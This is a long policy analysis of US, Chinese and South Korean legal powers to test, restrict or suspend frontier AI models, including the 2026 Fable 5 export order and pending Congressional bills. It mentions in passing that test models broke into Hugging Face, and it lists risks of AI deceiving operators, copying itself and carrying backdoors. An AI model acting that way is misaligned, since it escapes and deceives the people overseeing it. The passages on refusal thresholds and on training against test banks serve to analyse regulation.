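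Title I of the Act gives the president stronger powers to put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, require the company to accept contracts, and allocate materials and services. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, as Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) and Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Anthropic's model Claude without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If Anthropic refused, he would either invoke the Act or declare the company a "supply chain risk".

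The dispute wasn't about testing, but it prompted a useful analysis of what Title I might allow. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that this depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government could probably insist on priority access to a released model, but it has the least need for compulsion there, because testers would get the same version as other customers, with the same safeguards. A developer could more easily resist an order for an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, although its case for refusing would be weaker if it already gives such versions to outside evaluators.

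An order to run new tests would be harder still to defend, because developers don't normally sell evaluations of their own models as a service. Some federal agencies believe that the Act lets them demand products a company doesn't ordinarily make. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim very large powers from vague statutes.

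The findings that the president has to make are a further obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I requires a finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This test made sense for aluminium in 1951 but fits an AI model poorly, because a model can serve the army and the public at the same time, though the chips that run it may be scarce. The same problem would arise if the government used the allocation power to keep a dangerous model away from civilian customers.

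H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The change would prevent routine testing orders under Title I, but a president could still declare an emergency over AI.

A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and within days ask a court to suspend the order. Many companies would never go to court because, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat may be enough to change a company's behaviour, even if the government would eventually lose.

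### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government went beyond threats and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

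A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also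 find. It had received only verbal evidence from the government.

This was a poor way to settle a technical disagreement. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but no published standard defined what result would justify withdrawing the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), access to Mythos resumed for more than 100 approved American organisations on 26 June, and the government lifted the order four days later, although some limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the US.

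The order's main legal weakness is that using a model may not count as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

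Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away its technology because foreign companies can train a copy on the model's answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The model's weights fit the rules much better, but restricting only the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, not ordinary customers.

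The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein considers this claim arguable, but it wouldn't easily justify cutting off people who use the model to write emails. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

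A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the judges may never decide whether it was lawful.

Export law doesn't give the US Commerce Department a general power to test models. In principle, though, Commerce could refuse a licence until a developer agreed to a test, which would put great pressure on any company with many foreign customers or employees. If a company could prove that all its users and staff were American, export law would give Commerce no obvious way to stop a release.

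The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions, is a possible alternative. It lets the president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for an order like the one against Anthropic, because it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. The government could use the act as leverage in negotiations, but it would be an odd legal basis for requiring a biology test.

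### Testing as a condition of a contract

A federal agency can avoid most arguments about its power to compel testing when it is buying a model. Its contract can require the developer to provide a version without safeguards, allow 50 attempts per task and repeat the tests after every major update. Because the developer has agreed to these terms, the agency doesn't need a separate power to compel it.

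The Defense Department has recently used its contracts mainly to reduce developers' control over their models. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth directed the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts within 180 days, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The department could use the same purchasing power to require strict testing, but a developer could avoid the requirement by declining the contract and selling its model to other customers.

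An agency that punished a company for declining would have a weaker legal case. The government tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Rozenshtein calls "legally dubious". In June, the company was still in court fighting its exclusion from the Pentagon.

### Investigations by the FTC, Congress and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order companies to file special reports even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In an investigation, it can also demand documents and testimony.

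These powers are well suited to checking a company's claims. If Company B advertised its testing as rigorous, the FTC could demand the test logs and accuse it of deceiving customers. A company that made no safety claims would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would need to show that releasing the model was an unfair practice that caused or was likely to cause substantial harm to consumers.

The FTC's best way to require new tests is through a settlement or an order after a violation. It has often used these to require regular outside assessments of a company's privacy or security. But an order has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable data security without explaining what the company had to do. An order to test models "adequately" could fail for the same reason.

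Congressional committees can subpoena test results, internal emails and executives. The subpoena must serve a legitimate legislative purpose, which would be easy to show while Congress is considering AI laws. But a committee can't use a subpoena to make a company run a test, and enforcing a subpoena against a company that resists can take months or years in court. The main advantage of a subpoena is publicity, since an executive who has to explain at a televised hearing why the company hasn't run a biology test may decide to run it.

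State attorneys general have powers similar to the FTC's under their own consumer-protection laws, even in states with no law on frontier models. They can usually demand records before filing a lawsuit and can negotiate for outside testing in a settlement. A company could ask a judge to narrow a demand that went well beyond the suspected violation, such as a request for every test of every unreleased model.

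### Britain's voluntary system

The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testing bodies, has no statutory right of access to models. It is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with their developers. It can't fine a company that refuses testing or block the release of its model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the AI Office evaluate a model without the provider's consent.

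The institute's work on Fable and Mythos shows how much access a government can get by agreement. But the developer controls when testers start and which version they see, and can end the arrangement. British ministers would probably need a new Act of Parliament to test an unwilling developer's model.

The table compares these powers and includes the EU's for contrast. For the FTC and state attorneys general, it covers only general consumer-protection powers.

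| Power | Compel information | Compel a test | Block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: survey power | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Defense Production Act: Title I | Not its main purpose | Possible for a version the company already supplies, otherwise doubtful | Doubtful |
| Export controls | Yes, about exports and licences | Indirectly, as a condition of a licence | Foreign users only, and legally disputed |
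| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about the foreign dealings they cover | No clear power | Foreign users only, and doubtful |
| Government contracts | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | No, but the government can refuse to buy |
| FTC | Yes | Through a settlement or an order after a violation | Possible if the release breaks consumer law |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes | No | No |
| State attorneys general | Yes | Usually through a settlement or court order | Possible if the release breaks state law |
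| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No |
| European Commission under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, by testing the model itself | Yes, for models the Act covers |

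## Bills in Congress and the preemption of state law

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require outside assessment of frontier models. None had passed by early December 2026, and any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Some would also use preemption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces state law, to stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their own laws.

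### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most direct testing bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require companies that develop, own or substantially modify a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill has no revenue test, so a start-up without sales would have the same duties as Google.

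The Department of Energy could demand a system's code, training data and weights. Its testers would have to use jailbreaking techniques at least as good as those the department expects from real attackers. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure places for classified tests.

The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. Red teams could not measure this last risk with hacking tasks. The definition of loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Every current chatbot sometimes does this, so a useful test would measure how often it happens and how much harm it could do.

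A developer could release its system only if it had taken part and handed over what the department asked for. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and the developer could release the system the next day, however bad the report was. A developer that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Over a year, the minimum fine would come to $365 million, or about 1.8% of annual revenue of $20 billion.

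The bill doesn't specify how long a test may take or whether a developer may release a system before the test is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different plan that would require testing by CAISI before release but let developers proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. It points out that such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Such a deadline protects companies from regulatory delays, but it also gives them little reason to want the regulator to work faster.

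The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its main purpose is to collect evidence for a permanent system of oversight, and the department would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the bill's latest action.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill's intended compute threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A copy of the bill from the day before its introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), misprints this as "10✖26", which is 260.

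The duties depend on the developer's size, measured with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, must also publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
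- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by Commerce.

State laws mostly do not cover a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells only $300 million of services a year. Counting spending would bring it in, though a developer that sold almost nothing would still be exempt from the heavier duties. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a strange choice when better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

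The bill also covers a case that California's definition of catastrophic risk omits, in which a model helps people build a cyber weapon but people direct the attack themselves.

Company B, the invented developer with the vague framework and the weak benchmark, would have a harder time under this bill because Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If Company B were very large, the verifier would also have to judge at least every six months whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would have access to systems as well as documents, so it could test the model, but the bill doesn't expressly require testing.

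The standard for that judgement is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that causes $200 billion of damage, and its expected benefits are $30 billion:

Expected damage: 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

A verifier who only compared the two figures would find the risk acceptable. Many people who might suffer in the attack would disagree, especially since most of the benefits could go to others. The forecast of benefits would also come mainly from the company.

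If the verifier found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on it. Commerce would receive the results within 30 days of the original report. The bill penalises a developer for failing to send these documents, but it sets no express penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. A new model also does not need the verifier's approval before release.

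Only an emergency order could stop a release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that the export order against Fable 5 was unenforceable. The government could have replied that it was acting on a lesser security risk, which the clause doesn't cover.

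Developers might not have to hire a verifier until long after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire a verifier would start a year after Commerce licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. If Commerce did so on 1 January 2028, the duty would start on 1 January 2029.

### Shutdown powers and later proposals

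Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, under rules from the Department of Homeland Security. The requirement concerns control over a system rather than how dangerous its capabilities are. The rules would presumably determine whether and how companies have to test the switch.

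The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in but might not have covered it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|---|
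| Lead sponsors | Hawley and Blumenthal | Obernolte and Trahan | Lieu and Moran |
| Coverage | Systems above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Systems that cost over $100 million in compute to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
| Who tests or checks | Energy Department | Developer, auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier | Homeland Security sets the rules |
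| Against what | Likelihood of listed incidents, with no pass mark | The developer's framework, federal minimum requirements and, for the largest, whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Ability to stop or shut down the system |
| Does release depend on the result? | No, only on taking part | No, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | No result required for release is known, but Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident |
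| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Last known stage | Senate Commerce Committee | House committees, with a rewrite under way | House Homeland Security Committee |

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill with safety frameworks, an outside check on companies' work and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing.

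Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would require developers to test their models and have registered evaluators review them regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before a judge reviewed the case. Going to a judge first would protect companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic has reason to want after the suspension of its models in June, but it could delay the response to an emergency by days. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker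 than the FRONTIER Act.

### Executive Order 14365 and the courts

Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that lists what states may no longer regulate. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication when a company can't obey both, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left states no room to add their own rules. Different rules don't necessarily conflict. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

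An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, because it only instructs federal officials. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore relies on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband grants.

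The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before a court had ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the commission's theory would lead to a court ruling.

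There is no federal statute on frontier models for California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier law to conflict with. To challenge one of these laws in court, the federal government would therefore probably need a constitutional argument, for example that the law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak.

Political pressure has moved faster than the bills in Congress. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but that it then died in the state Senate.

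### What Congress would take from the states

Congress has been moving towards narrower preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed three years of preemption, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its preemption clause, section 9, has no end date but covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

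Trahan's office wrote in July that the clause was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| State duty | Effect of section 9 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments (all three) | Removed |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks (all three) | Removed |
| Report critical safety incidents (all three) | Removed |
| Hire an auditor every year (Illinois) | Removed |
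| File a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | Probably removed |
| Follow the developer's own framework (all three) | Disputable |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Probably kept |

Whether section 9 would preempt a state duty to follow a framework is open to dispute, because the section defines the subject of transparency as the disclosure of policies and test results. A state could argue that requiring a company to carry out its tests is different from requiring disclosure. The company would answer that the duty makes little sense without a published framework.

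The clause also bans only "new" substantive obligations, so California's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover duties in force since January 2026. But the clause stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the summary from Trahan's office leaves little doubt that the sponsors wanted it to cover California's existing duties.

A more serious problem is that Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, American law might not require any company to have a framework.

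The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause, so the state duties would continue alongside federal testing. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects as section 9. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a "floor", meaning states could add stronger protections.

Trahan adopted this idea in November. According to her new summary, her bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and displace weaker ones, but she hasn't released the text. It may be hard to decide which law is more protective. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years would need an auditor under Illinois law but not under the FRONTIER Act. The reverse would be true for a company with $300 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending. Comparing the laws company by company would preserve the most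 protection, but businesses would still face the several sets of rules that preemption was supposed to replace.

### One federal standard or several state laws

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar argument from Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. He said that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses and could make some services withdraw from a state.

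CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. It is weak evidence against three frontier laws that largely copy one another and put their main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

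A better argument for a federal law is that pathogens and cyberattacks can cross state borders, and states lack the classified knowledge needed to test models for either risk. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposes broad preemption, because states acted when Congress didn't and can show it what works. He said of the proposed three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

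Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. This seems the best approach for testing, where current laws don't conflict much. It would also remove most of the reason for preemption, since a company that met a strong federal standard would already meet nearly all state requirements.

In June, according to CNA, Anthropic argued that states should stay free to pass their own AI laws unless Congress enacts a strong one. The company's own draft would take away some of that freedom. Whether states would gain enough in return depends on how strong the federal tests would be, and the draft leaves much of the assessment to evaluators whom the developers may pay.

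Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan may go ahead with her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. She would probably still need Republican votes, because ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

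## China, South Korea and other national laws

China has required assessments of many public AI services since August 2023. The Chinese test has a numerical pass mark, which the EU and the three US states lack. But it mainly measures whether a model gives unlawful or offensive answers, so a model that could help someone make a weapon could still pass. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the Western laws, although the government believed at the time that no existing model met the law's criteria.

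### Who has to file in China

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" to conduct a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies in July 2023. The quoted wording is from the English text in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

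The phrase is vague, but it shows that the drafters were worried about services that can influence public opinion, such as a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people. A program that removes scratches from old photographs probably can't do that. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version narrowed this to services that could affect opinion or mobilise people.

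Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in AGORA's translation, limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. A company that is still developing a model, or uses one only internally, doesn't have to file. The Measures would therefore not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, even if a Chinese company had built them.

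The duty doesn't depend on training compute either. A small model behind a popular chatbot needs an assessment, but a model trained with 10^27 operations doesn't if only its developer's engineers use it. This makes sense for a law about public opinion, but a law about cyberattacks would have more reason to require an assessment of the large model than of the small one.

### How a provider assesses its service

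The Measures don't explain how to conduct the assessment. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first detailed instructions in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Under these requirements, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The provider must record whether the service conforms to each provision, give evidence, and submit the report when it files.

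If the provider carries out the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The legal representative can sign in two of these roles. None of the US state laws requires a senior manager to sign the test results personally.

A service that misses some requirements isn't automatically rejected. The provider can show that a different measure achieves the same safety effect, or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements, and TC260-003 doesn't specify how the authorities should respond. A company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model must use one that has already gone through filing.

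GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, so it isn't compulsory in itself. But it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, and regulators can use it as a reference (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). A provider that ignored it would have to persuade regulators that its own method was good enough. Companies that sell these services, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard alongside universities and government bodies.

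### The 31 risks and the question banks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets;
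- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or endangering someone's health;
- two kinds of poor answer, grossly inaccurate and useless ones, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider then writes test questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The bank must cover every language and type of content the service supports, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

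Two smaller question banks test when a model refuses to answer. One contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other contains at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and national heroes, as well as gender and health. It discourages providers from making a model safe by having it refuse anything that sounds political.

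Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples that the standard suggests:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | The chatbot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 930 acceptable (93%): pass |
| Answers to the main bank, checked with software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 915 acceptable (91.5%): pass |
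| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%): pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%): fail |

The chatbot fails because it is too cautious. It may refuse at most 15 of the questions in the last row, so the company has to make it answer at least three more of them without making it answer too many of the questions it should refuse.

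The provider must also test its training data. People must check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider can't train on that source. Neither the EU Code nor the state laws have comparable quotas for training data.

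The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard, but the sample sizes, question bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". In TC260-003, by contrast, the sample sizes and all the pass marks were requirements.

CSET, which translated both documents, wrote in its introduction to the 2025 standard that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were. It cited cutthroat competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. The standard requires another assessment only after "important" updates, so a company that updates its model every few weeks may well be tempted to treat an update as too minor to need one.

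### Why a dangerous model can pass

The standard doesn't include a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, write malicious software or copy itself to another computer. Some answers about weapons could still count as failures under headings such as terrorism, national security or content that other laws prohibit. But the pass marks are poorly suited to these dangers.

The chatbot in the example passed the first test with 70 unacceptable answers, a failure rate of 7%. The standard gives all of these answers equal weight, so a rude remark about people from another province counts as much as a working method for producing nerve gas. A 7% failure rate may be tolerable for rude remarks, but one usable answer about nerve gas could be enough for an attacker.

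There is also no minimum score for each risk. If the main bank contains 2,000 questions and only 50 are about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still pass if it gave no more than 75 other unacceptable answers. Such a model would probably fail the refusal test, because that test also covers terrorism, but it has no minimum score for each risk either.

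A more basic problem is that the test measures what a model will write, not what it can do. A refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen counts as an acceptable answer, even if the model could give the method. The standard has no equivalent of the EU Code's elicitation rules, which are meant to get past such refusals.

The Chinese standard comes closest to a capability assessment where it requires testers to judge the model's original output, before any other processing, so the provider can't improve the score with a filter that deletes bad answers. But the model may still refuse requests as it was trained to, and testers don't have to try to get around those refusals. The standard's cybersecurity rules are meant to protect the service, for example by searching the model for "backdoors" (hidden triggers that make it misbehave). They don't cover the model's ability to attack other systems.

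This gap is most serious for models with downloadable weights, which several leading Chinese companies publish. Once a user has fine-tuned such a model to stop refusing, the original version's 96% refusal rate is irrelevant.

The provider also writes its own questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it has no rule to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A provider could therefore train its model to refuse the exact questions in the bank and pass easily, but learn little about how the model would respond to a slightly different question. Under the EU Code, signatories should keep test questions out of the training data.

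The test can still serve its main purpose. A regulator that wants to know whether a chatbot insults ethnic minorities or repeats banned political content gets a number it can compare across services and check by rerunning the test. Company B, the invented developer with the vague framework, would have found these rules harder to satisfy than California's, because it would have needed at least 3,000 questions and four passing scores, but it could have met them without running any hacking tasks.

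### Where Chinese documents mention dangerous capabilities

The general provisions of TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Providers were also supposed to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the document contained no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage.

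The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, is more detailed. It discusses people losing control of advanced AI and the misuse of models to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. But it is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law is binding and has been in force since 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. This gives regulators a good basis for a rule on dangerous capabilities, but the article itself doesn't require developers to test for them.

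| Document | Legal force | Treatment of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Require a security assessment, with no specific test of these capabilities |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Technical document for use in filing | Told providers to watch for them, without a test |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard, used in filing | No specific mention |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Discusses weapons and loss of control |
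| Cybersecurity Law, as amended (2026) | Binding | General commitment by the state to assess AI risks |

Two companion standards to GB/T 45654 are also recommended standards. They cover training data and the people who label it, but not what a finished model can do.

China could add a capability test quite easily, because providers already have to send the government a report and TC260 could add a hacking or biology test to the list without a new law. Covering models before their public launch, or models that companies use only internally, would be harder because the Measures apply to public services.

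### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree uses the same compute figure as California, New York and Illinois, but compute alone isn't enough. As 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains, the safety duty in Article 32 applies only to a system that meets three conditions:

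1. its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
2. it uses the most advanced AI technology;
3. it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition makes the duty somewhat circular. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and doesn't test it for biological risk. The developer could argue that it has no evidence of a broad and serious danger, so the system doesn't meet the third condition and there is no duty to look for such a danger. The ministry could reply that the condition refers to possible effects, and that a highly capable model could obviously have them. The EU's presumption of systemic risk above its compute threshold avoids most of this problem.

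The decree's threshold is based on the total number of operations in training, however long they take. IAPP and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* both mistakenly describe it as 10^26 operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Reaching that speed would take roughly 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

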